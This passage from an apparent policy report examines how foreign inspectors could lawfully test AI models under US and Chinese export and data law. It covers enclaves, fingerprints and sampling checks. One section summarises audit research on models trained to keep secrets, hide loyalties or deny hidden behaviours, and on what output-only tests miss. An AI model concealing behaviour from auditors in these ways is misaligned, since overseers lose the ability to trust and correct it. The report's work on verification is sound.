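In case D, a private evaluator or a foreign research institute can probably read the training data without approval under Articles 36 and 41, as long as the data contains no state secrets and the inspector does not pass it to an enforcement body. If the inspector works for a foreign regulator, the developer should get approval first. The law is unclear about the agency's inspector, so a careful developer would ask whether it needs approval.

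The audit inspections show that China can give such approval even for sensitive companies, and they offer a workable method. A Chinese ministry could approve the visit and receive the files from the developer. The inspector would then choose which parts to sample, read passages containing personal information on a screen, and leave with findings. The inspector must be free to choose the samples, because those selected by officials would reveal little about the rest.

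Training data can contain billions of documents, though, far more than the thousands of pages of audit papers that thirty people can read in nine weeks. An AI inspector would therefore need to run searches on the developer's computers.

The method suits weights even less well, because a copy of the weights is most of the product, while audit papers only describe a business. China agreed to let American inspectors keep the audit papers they needed, but it would have far more reason to refuse a request to keep an unpublished model.

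The United States also had unusually strong leverage. Refusing inspections would have shut Chinese companies out of the world's largest stock market, and the accounting firms had already registered with the American board. A Chinese AI developer that turns an inspector away now faces no penalty of that size. A large market such as the EU could threaten to exclude uninspected models, but the developer might prefer to withdraw, as the state-owned companies did in 2022. It could then keep training and using its models in China, and foreign inspectors might never see the models that most worried their governments.

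## China's controls on exporting AI technology

Besides its rules on data, China has laws on exporting technology, and in October 2026 the government proposed bringing the most powerful AI models under them. If the proposal becomes final, a developer will need an export licence before it sends such a model's unpublished weights abroad, but foreigners will still be able to query the model over a network without one.

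### The export catalogue and the dual-use list

China controls technology exports through two systems. *AI 企业出海（三）*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun (2026), describes them as parallel and only partly overlapping.

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export matters more for AI. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue it under the Foreign Trade Law. *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the rules. Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. They may freely export any other technology but must register the contract.

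Getting a licence takes two steps. Under State Council regulations, officials first have 30 working days to decide whether to accept the export in principle. The company may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign recipient and sign a contract only after they accept. Officials then have another 15 working days to decide on the licence itself. The two reviews can take up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. A foreign institute that wanted a copy of a restricted model could not settle the terms with the developer until officials had accepted the export in principle.

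Companies may not export prohibited technology "under any circumstances", according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the catalogue's July 2025 edition by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Since 2020 the catalogue has restricted exports of technology for recommending content to users, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. The 2025 edition appears to have no entry for general-purpose AI models.

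The other system rests on the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military items, nuclear items and dual-use items (civilian items with military uses). The Commerce Ministry and the customs administration publish a list of the dual-use items that need a licence, most recently in the *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). General-purpose AI models do not appear to be on that list either.

Two provisions of the Export Control Law could still affect an inspection. The law covers any Chinese citizen or organization that provides a controlled item to a foreign organization or individual, apparently even inside China. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. The law also requires a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the export could endanger national security or help someone make weapons of mass destruction.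 Such a notice from the authorities would work much like an American is-informed letter. Without one, the catalogue is what a developer of ordinary AI models has to watch.

### The draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48 (2026), the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

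The thresholds are in an annex, which Rong Zhihui (2026) summarizes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Wind Window. The "core technology" of a large model would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten in the world in capabilities. The American entry of January 2025 uses the same figure for training operations.

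The size test would cover models that fall below the training threshold. Many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. This is less than a tenth of the training threshold, but the developer would need a licence because of the model's size.

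The ranking test is harder to apply because benchmarks rank models differently, and a model can drop out of the top ten when a U.S. company releases a new one. A developer planning an inspection three months ahead might not know whether the test will apply on the day of the inspection.

According to Rong, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The proposal would make little difference to DeepSeek, though, because the ministries would exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and DeepSeek has published that model's weights. Baidu could not use the exemption for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Like the American exclusion for published technology, the exemption presumably doesn't cover an open model's unpublished checkpoints.

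Two more entries depend on the training data. A model that was trained on China's "important data" and provides services would need an export licence, and the ministries would ban exports of any model trained on "core data", the most strictly protected class. Both entries apply to models of any size, as Yuyuan Tantian (2026) points out in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster.

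The catalogue's data entries could be the hardest to comply with, because a developer that trained on the open web may not know whether its data includes either class. The data-transfer rules protect a developer until officials identify its data as important, but it is unclear whether the catalogue would offer the same protection.

The draft also covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Rong lists several alternative thresholds, each combined with tests of accuracy or speed:

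| Ability | Minimum scale | Main performance tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chains of 20 subtasks | 80% accuracy in dividing up the task; 90% of subtasks succeed |
| Teamwork | 60 agents working at once | No more than twice one agent's time; 85% consistency |
| Using tools | 200 outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; 90% success when combining three or more |

Exporting an agent at this level would require a licence. If the agent mainly served critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, the ministries would ban its export. To test an agent properly, an evaluator needs both the model and the software that connects it to its tools. Exporting a copy of that software could therefore require a licence even if the model's weights were already public.

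Another proposed ban covers AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Advanced general models can do some of both. The ministries probably mean to ban only tools built for hacking, because a literal reading might ban all of these models, which would leave little purpose for the separate entries that only require a licence for large models. Even then, a developer has reason to be careful with the programs it uses to test its own models' hacking abilities, which foreign evaluators often ask to see.

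### The registration duty already in force

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect on the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on a Commerce Ministry website before it exports any technology named in the draft. The duty includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It applies in four situations:

- the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
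- it licenses technology located in China for use abroad;
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- the Commerce Ministry expressly requires registration, for example by sending a notice.

To register, the company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained the same day that the company itself decides whether its technology matches the draft list. The announcement sets no waiting period and does not require approval for the export, so for now registering is much less demanding than getting a licence.

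Early evidence suggests that registration is quick. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and another large developer, MiniMax, had registered by 23 October and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. But the government has said it wants to encourage open-source releases, and officials might examine a form much more closely if it named a foreign government as the recipient of an unpublished model.

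Companies must also register technologies that the ministries propose to ban. In principle, a developer could therefore register a model trained on core data and send it abroad before the final catalogue bans its export. This would be risky, because the Foreign Trade Law also lets the government temporarily ban technology outside the catalogue.

### What the ministries want, and what others see in it

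The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. For AI, the ministry's main stated reason is safety. It fears that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI hacking tools against power grids, military systems or government computers, and it wants AI to remain under human control. It also says it wants to support open-source development and international exchange.

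The safety argument explains the entry on malicious code well. It explains less well why the same list includes memory-chip designs and methods for making solar cells, though the ministry says solar technology has growing uses in defence and space. Yuyuan Tantian is more open about strategy, writing that the system should help officials catch sensitive technology that leaves China disguised as ordinary business and give China more influence over international rules.

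Rong traces the proposal partly to Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. This history helps explain the registration rule about foreign owners and controllers, which has little to do with inspections. Rong also sees the list as a bargaining chip for China in international talks on AI.

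Outside China, analysts have mostly discussed the effects on trade. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) cites Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, who thinks the proposal shows that the US-China trade truce is fragile and that Washington may retaliate. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics notes that an export control is usually not a ban. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) make a similar point.

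The ministries left a much stricter option out of the October draft, which supports Xu's view. They had been discussing controls with Chinese companies since June, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that one option was to keep the most capable future models inside the country.

None of the stated aims concerns foreign inspectors, but Yuyuan Tantian does discuss safety testing. It argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many research institutes and governments can assess AI's risks without leading in the technology. The argument relies heavily on open-weight models, which foreigners can already download and test, so it is less encouraging for inspectors than it sounds.

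### Using a model and holding a copy

The ministry also explained which ways of offering a Chinese model to foreigners will count as technology exports once the catalogue is final, which matters directly to inspectors. The test is whether restricted technology leaves China. The catalogue does not apply when foreigners use a restricted model through a programming interface, an app, a website or an online software service, because the technology stays in China. A company that installs the model abroad exports the technology and needs a licence. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department required a licence even for foreigners who only queried Anthropic's two models.

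The ministry also leaves "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device outside the controls, although these give users some weights. Officials presumably think that a version small enough for a phone reveals little. The ministry considers the risk fairly low when a company installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad. The company can then get an automatic licence, which officials would issue almost as soon as it applied.

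In its assurance about network use, the ministry mentions only restricted models, not those whose export it would ban. The same reasoning should apply to a model trained on core data, since using it over a network does not move its weights either. But a developer would want written confirmation before letting a foreign government query such a model.

### Three requests to a Chinese developer

Suppose a developer in Beijing has an unreleased, closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters, and no one has identified important or core data in its training set. Britain's AI Security Institute asks to test the model over a network, view its weights in Beijing, and receive a copy in London.

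| Request | Registration duty now | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Testing over a network | None | No licence |
| Viewing the weights in Beijing | Probably none | Probably no licence |
| A copy in London | Probably applies | Licence needed |

The announcement does not list inspection among the situations it covers, so whether the controls apply depends on what the institute receives. Testers who query the model from London get neither ownership of the technology nor a licence to use it outside China in the ordinary sense, a reading that the ministry's explanation of network use supports. But if the developer sent a confidential description of its training method to help the testers, it could be exporting a trade secret, which the State Council's regulations treat as technology.

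Unlike American export law, the catalogue has no deemed-export rule. During the visit to Beijing, the weights stay in China, and their owner and controller don't change. The developer could therefore probably let inspectors of any nationality run supervised tests without registering, unless the ministry sent it a notice.

What the inspectors learn might count as a technology export, which State Council regulations define as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, in any form, including technical services. As in case B, the inspectors would learn much more from the developer's engineers than from looking at the weights. The ministry could regard long discussions with the engineers as technical cooperation. Liu and colleagues observe that since 2025 officials have increasingly looked beyond formal changes of ownership when they examine AI deals. The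 developer would be wise to let the inspectors take away test results but not explanations of how it built the model.

The dual-use system could apply if the Commerce Ministry notified the developer that giving the weights to foreigners could endanger national security. The developer might then need a licence even to let the inspectors examine the weights in its own office, because the Export Control Law covers providing an item to a foreign organization as well as sending it abroad.

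Sending a copy to London fits the registration rules much better. The institute would need the developer's permission to run the model, and that permission is a licence to use Chinese technology abroad. The developer could argue that a free loan for safety tests is not a commercial licence, but the announcement makes no exception for free or temporary use. Registering costs little, so the developer has little reason to rely on that argument.

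Once the catalogue is final, the developer would need a full licence to give the institute a copy of the model. The ministry has promised automatic licences for several kinds of export, including open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards, but not for safety testing. The developer might therefore find it easier to publish the model than to share it with the institute alone, as can happen under American rules.

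The institute might avoid this by organizing the test as joint research, if the ministry accepted that description. Or the developer could keep the copy in its own cloud in Europe, under an automatic licence, and let the institute test it there. The international agency in Vienna would face the same choices. The ministry also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, but only for building up members' AI abilities, sharing technology and making rules. An inspection might count as making rules, though the ministry has not said so.

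If officials found that the developer had trained the model on core data, the final catalogue would prohibit exporting the copy, and the developer could not get a licence to send it to London or Vienna. A treaty would have to cover such models explicitly.

In case D, the foreign inspector asks only to read training data in Beijing. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Ministry was also considering controls on training data. The October draft, as Rong describes it, uses training data to classify models but does not list the data itself, so the catalogue probably does not stop the inspector from reading it. But the inspector might find maps or industrial records that officials then identify as important or core data. The developer would then need a licence to export a model it had thought was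 unrestricted, or could not export it at all. A developer with customers abroad therefore has a reason not to let anyone examine the data too closely.

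## Inspection that leaves weights and data where they are

Export and data-transfer rules mostly apply when a foreigner receives a copy of something or learns what is in it. An inspection can avoid many of these rules if inspectors send their tests to the model and receive only the results. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, mainly to protect trade secrets, and have paid less attention to export law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI agreements, leaves legal barriers out of its analysis, though it notes that they "may bind earlier than technical limits".

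### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and it signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software the enclave is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates.

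Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use an enclave to keep two secrets at once. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, which it might otherwise train on, deliberately or by accident. The procedure has five steps:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave, perhaps from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other advantage.
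2. Both parties check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the program that runs them. The evaluator uploads the questions and any program needed to analyse the answers.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, and software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
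5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they chose.

Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried an early version of this kind of inspection in 2024. In place of a secret model and secret test questions, they used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions. The run took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

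In the 2026 pilot, which used real secrets, the non-profit evaluator AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers. Encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took far more of the effort.

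AVERI still had to trust Google on several points. Rewriting all of Google's private code to use only approved operations would have been too much work, so AVERI could not check every part. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. A friendly evaluator might accept this, but an inspector from a rival state probably would not. Every enclave also depends on the chip's manufacturer to keep its keys safe, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. The enclaves in these pilots run on American chips, which a Chinese developer has reason to distrust.

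Another difficulty is that large models do not fit on one chip. The pilot used one Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs at least 25 such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy report from one chip may reveal little about a system spread over many. An auditor can instead test a compressed copy of the model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave makes this copy, so the auditor knows that it comes from the full model, though it may not behave exactly like it.

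### Enclaves under American and Chinese law

If the enclave is in the United States, the weights stay in the country and the inspector never sees them. This is a stronger position than ordinary service access because the inspector may receive only a score instead of the model's full answers. In the 2026 pilot, however, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand. A foreign inspector who did the same could receive controlled technology in an answer, as in case A.

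The code review in step 4 is a bigger problem. In case B, a Chinese inspector who reads the source code the developer has not hidden receives a release, just as if there were no enclave. The developer could hide more of the code, or an American auditor could review it and tell the agency only whether it passed. The agency would then have to trust the developer or the auditor that the enclave's test of the model was genuine.

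An enclave would not have avoided the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which covered even foreigners who only queried the models, as inspectors do in an enclave test. An enclave also does not avoid the arms rules on defense services, which apply wherever the weights are.

An enclave in Beijing keeps a Chinese developer's weights in China, so the technology catalogue should not apply. Training data is more complicated because Chinese regulators count remote searches of a database as sending data abroad. If a program searches the data and the inspector in Vienna receives only a total, no personal information or important data leaves China. But Article 36, which bans giving data to foreign enforcement bodies without approval, covers any recorded information. That could include the total, so a foreign regulator should still ask for approval.

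### What the encryption exclusions cover

A developer might prefer to send encrypted weights to an enclave abroad, such as one at the agency's site in Vienna. American law has two exclusions for encrypted material, one in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* and a stricter one for arms data in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

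| Condition | EAR 734.18 | ITAR 120.54 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software | Sending, taking or storing unclassified technical data |
| Encryption | End to end, to a US government standard or equally effective | End to end, to the same standard or at least as strong as 128-bit AES, a common cipher |
| Who may receive it | No limit stated | The sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorization |
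| Excluded countries | No deliberate storage in countries under a US arms embargo | No deliberate sending to, or storage in, countries on the State Department's denial list, and no sending from them |

"End to end" means that the material stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and recipient can be the same person. Under both rules, access to the encrypted file is not a release. An American developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt and the key in California without exporting the weights, even if German technicians can copy the file. The exclusion would not cover a backup in Shanghai.

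None of this helps an inspector who needs to read the material, because the developer needs the same permission to hand over the decryption key as to hand over the weights. Under the ITAR, the agency isn't a valid recipient of even the encrypted file unless it already has authorization.

An enclave in Vienna falls between these two situations. The developer sends the weights to a machine that only it can unlock, so it is arguably both sender and recipient, and sending and storing the weights fit the EAR exclusion quite well. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the exclusion covers "sending, taking, or storing" without mentioning running. The developer could argue that no foreigner ever has a readable copy. BIS could reply that a working copy is serving a foreign user in Austria. Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have settled the point, so a careful developer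 would treat the arrangement as an export. For civilian weights, this would matter mainly if BIS sent the developer a letter or put weights back on its list.

China's rules appear to have no matching exclusion, and weights sent to Vienna leave China even if they are encrypted. The Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for a company's own cloud abroad. These might help, because a spokesperson said, according to Xinhua, that they would also cover similar situations in which the risk is relatively controllable. A developer could try to persuade officials that a sealed enclave is such a situation.

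### A fingerprint of the tested model

Inspectors also need to know, months later, that the model in use is the one they tested. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Even a slight change to one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so the enclave can give the inspector the fingerprint of the weights it loads without revealing them. After an accident, or at the next inspection, an enclave can compute the fingerprint of the model then in use, and the inspector compares the two.

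The fingerprint is easy to share under both countries' laws. It contains no information about how to build or run the model, so it is unlikely to count as technology, and it doesn't describe any person. Fingerprints of short, guessable data need more care, because someone could find the telephone number behind a fingerprint by trying every possible number. The developer can prevent this by mixing a long random secret into the data before fingerprinting it.

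Even if the fingerprint matches, the developer could be answering its customers with a different model from the one tested. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a remedy called a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof can show that a particular answer came from the model with a particular fingerprint.

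Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, especially for training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed almost a second to prove each training step of a model with 10 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger. Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic would take less computation. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspector's equipment fingerprints and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the building. The operator must later show, on request, that the work it declared matches those records.

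### A neutral data centre under joint guard

If neither side trusts the other's building, they could run the tests at a third site. No such data centre exists, but the proposals suggest how one might work. Before it opened, inspectors would compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Both sides would guard it and install tamper-evident cameras, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also borrows from the agency. The developer would bring in its weights, the inspectors would run the agreed tests, and both sides would check the result before it left.

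Scher and Thiergart write that such a centre might require new construction in a neutral country and possibly years of joint work before both sides trusted the chips, because any company in the supply chain could have hidden a weakness in them.

This arrangement lacks the main legal advantage of the other two, because the weights cross a border. For an American developer, that is an export however good the guards are, as in case C. The draft catalogue would apply to a Chinese developer. The guards could still make a licence easier to get, since they reduce the risk of theft.

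The researcher Naci Cankaya has proposed putting the guarded room inside the developer's own data centre, so that the weights don't have to cross a border. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a simplified version, called the Glass Perimeter. Each side uses only its own computers, and the two sides' machines are connected by optical fibre so that their electronics never touch. One of the inspector's computers fingerprints every answer that leaves the building. The inspector then picks some answers at random, and the developer sends the weights and the original question into a sealed room. Another of the inspector's computers repeats the calculation there and reports only whether the answer matched and was within the rules.

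The number of checks this takes does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the answers break the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the answers break the rules, and after 10,000 that less than 0.03% do.

The sealed room is a legal weakness of the proposal because a computer belonging to a foreign government holds a readable copy of the weights there. If weights count as technology under export-control law, giving them to that computer could well be a deemed export, even if the computer is in Texas and can send out only a verdict. China's Export Control Law could have the same effect on a foreign government's computer in Beijing. The developer could own the computer instead, but then the inspector would have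 no reason to trust it. Both governments would probably have to expressly authorize the arrangement.

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which records network traffic and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish what it finds, including failures. About 40 people attended a workshop in Berkeley on verifying AI treaties. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* names the transfer of confidential material into the secure facility as a key challenge, and export law also applies to that transfer.

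### What inspectors lose

An inspector who holds the weights can notice something odd and write a new test for it the same day. In an enclave, the developer has to review each new program first, which slows the inspector down and reveals to the developer what the inspector suspects. Trask and colleagues list several kinds of test for which evaluators now ask for the weights, such as reading a model's activations or altering them to steer its behaviour. An enclave could run most of these tests, since it contains the weights, but the inspector would have to plan them in advance.

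How much this matters depends on what output tests alone would miss. Most outside evaluators still see only outputs, according to Brundage and colleagues. In one experiment from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model trained to keep a secret replied that it had no information about the user's gender, while its activations pointed strongly to "female". The example shows that outputs and activations can disagree, but the researchers picked it for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often they do. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that output tests mostly missed a hidden loyalty that a check of the training data could reveal.

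The largest comparison is less favourable to deep access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used only outputs and raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined or altered activations were less effective. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but one of them lowered the investigator's overall success rate.

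These results don't show that inspectors can do without the weights, because the investigator was a small model that often failed to use good evidence, and a human expert might do better with the same tools. The best output-only tools also require the tester to bypass the usual conversation format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. But the results suggest that an inspector who can't have custody should first ask for unrestricted querying and a way to check the training data, both of which an enclave can provide.

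### Checking for a banned dataset

Suppose an agreement forbids developers to train on a collection of 50,000 laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses. An inspector in Vienna wants to know whether a developer complied, and the developer will reveal only "yes" or "no".

Liu and Sharma's method could supply most of the evidence. During training, the developer's software fingerprints the weights before and after each step, along with the data used in that step, and adds these records to a signed chain that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded weights. To hide the protocols, the developer would have to falsify some steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of 100 false steps is repeated. The chance falls to 5% for 300 false steps and to less than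 1% for 500.

When training ends, a program in an enclave checks that the chain leads to the finished model and compares the data records with fingerprints of the protocols. The inspector can send these fingerprints instead of the protocols, which might be too dangerous to export. If more than, say, 100 protocols match, the enclave outputs "yes". The parties need a threshold because a few passages may have entered the training data innocently through news articles or textbooks.

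The answer contains no technology, personal information or important data, so the developer can send it from California or Beijing to Vienna under the ordinary export and transfer rules. The developer should still limit the number of questions, because an inspector who could ask about any text could gradually map the whole training set. A "yes" about one patient's file would also be personal information about that patient.

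A "no" also has limits, because fingerprints match exact text. A developer could translate or paraphrase the protocols, or train a second model on them and use that model's answers as training data. Liu and Sharma tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, on which the method made training at most 19% slower, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger. Their fast version also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption when a government backs the developer. They designed the method for models whose weights the checker can see. To catch a false claim that data was left out, the checker also needs the training data, so for a closed model both the weights and the data would have to be inside the enclave.

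### When the answer itself is sensitive

One objection to all these arrangements is that even a one-word answer can be controlled or secret. A "yes" might reveal that a model can design a nerve agent, or that a Chinese developer trained on military maps.

The objection is fairly weak for export control. Nobody can learn how to make a nerve agent from a bare "yes", so it is hardly technology or technical data. Detailed scores can reveal more. If a model gets 312 of 500 secret questions right, and 311 when the inspector removes one question and repeats the test, the inspector learns that the model answered that question correctly. An enclave can prevent this by blocking nearly identical tests. The parties could also agree to a less detailed result. For example, the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) can prove that training stayed within agreed quotas for each type of data without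 showing which documents the developer used.

Secrecy law is harder to satisfy, because a fact can be secret even if it is useless for building anything. Officials would do better to review the questions before anyone runs the test, and agree then to release whatever the answer is. If they instead reviewed each result before it left the enclave and withheld only the bad ones, the inspector would soon learn that a withheld result was a bad one.

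## Treaties, licences and exemptions written for inspectors

A secure enclave avoids some legal trouble, but an inspector who wants to read source code or hold the weights will still need the law to allow it. A simple argument against such access is that the law forbids companies to give controlled items to foreigners, and international inspectors are foreigners, so international inspection is unlawful.

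Export law usually requires a licence and seldom imposes an outright ban. Since November 2026 the American control list has had no entry for model weights. The few outright bans cover things such as American nuclear-weapon secrets and, if China's draft catalogue becomes final, models trained on core data.

The second premise is true but incomplete. The EAR count international organizations as foreign persons, but they also make special rules for some foreigners because of their work, including weapons inspectors. Foreign inspectors have visited American chemical plants and nuclear sites for decades. So the conclusion holds only for the few things the law bans outright. For everything else, it depends on whether the existing exemptions cover AI and, if not, who could extend them.

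### The American exception for inspectors

BIS's licence exception GOV is for governments and international inspectors. Its text is in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and four parts are relevant to AI.

| Who may receive items | What the exception covers | Could it cover weights for an AI inspection? |
|---|---|---|
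| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom | Goods and software for nuclear safeguards | No |
| The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Its equipment, and technology that its inspectors learn about at a site | No |
| Agencies of "cooperating governments" | Most items, for official use | Yes for Britain's AI Security Institute, probably not for an international agency |
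| Partners in a US government programme | Most items the programme needs | Possibly, if the United States joined the inspections |

The chemical part is the best model for an AI rule, though it doesn't itself apply to AI. It lets foreign inspectors receive controlled technology about a site by looking at equipment, talking to staff in the United States or abroad, and using elsewhere what they have learned. In case B, the Chinese inspector wants to do much the same at an AI developer's office. BIS has therefore already accepted that deemed exports to foreign inspectors need no licence when a treaty calls for the inspection, provided the inspectors keep business information strictly confidential. The text mentions technology at the site but not source code, so an AI version would have to add source code.

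The nuclear part is narrower. It covers the tools inspectors use, which the agency must keep under its control and return when it no longer needs them. That works for a radiation detector, but returning a file doesn't prove that nobody copied it. This part also excludes technology, and BIS classified weights as technology in 2025.

Britain's institute could rely on the provision for cooperating governments, which covers a listed group of countries plus Singapore and Taiwan. An international organization qualifies only if all its member governments do. BIS gives the United Nations and the World Bank as examples that don't qualify, and an agency that included China wouldn't either. An agency made up only of American allies could qualify, but China would have little reason to trust it or let it in.

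The last part looks the most promising for case C. A developer could use it to send items abroad in support of an American arrangement with an international organization. The developer would need a contract with an American agency, and the head of the responsible US agency would have to approve the items and recipients in writing. The items must not be controlled by BIS because of chemical or biological weapons. The arrangement must be in operation and "authorized by law". A treaty or statute would provide that authorization, but an informal understanding between the White House and a few other governments might not.

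None of this matters much while weights need no licence. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, points out that the end of the 2025 rule left the government's underlying powers intact, and BIS could list weights again. Exceptions are also easy to take away. A new entry can limit which ones apply, as the 2025 entry did. Under the general restrictions in the eCFR, BIS can also suspend or revoke a single exporter's right to use them. The June 2026 order to Anthropic required an "individually-validated license", which suggests no standing exception would have satisfied it.

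### What chemical and nuclear inspectors may see

Exceptions allow a company to show material to inspectors but do not require it to. Congress has also passed laws that can require companies to admit inspectors, first for the Chemical Weapons Convention and later for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about civil nuclear work and wider access to it.

The chemical law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, starts from a broad right. Inspectors may look at everything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records and files. The limits come afterwards:

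- An FBI agent accompanies every visit to a private plant, but environmental and workplace-safety regulators may not come along, presumably so that companies needn't fear a second inspection in disguise.
- The President may object to any individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.
- Financial, personnel and research data are off limits unless the Convention requires access to them.
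- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.

A plant's owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code, and the government must then get a warrant. For a routine inspection, officials must show a judge that the Convention covers the plant and that the agency selected it properly. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An agreement for each facility can settle many details beforehand, including which "areas, equipment, computers, records, data, and samples" are open to inspectors (GovInfo). An AI developer could use such an agreement to name the servers, model versions and logs that inspectors may examine.

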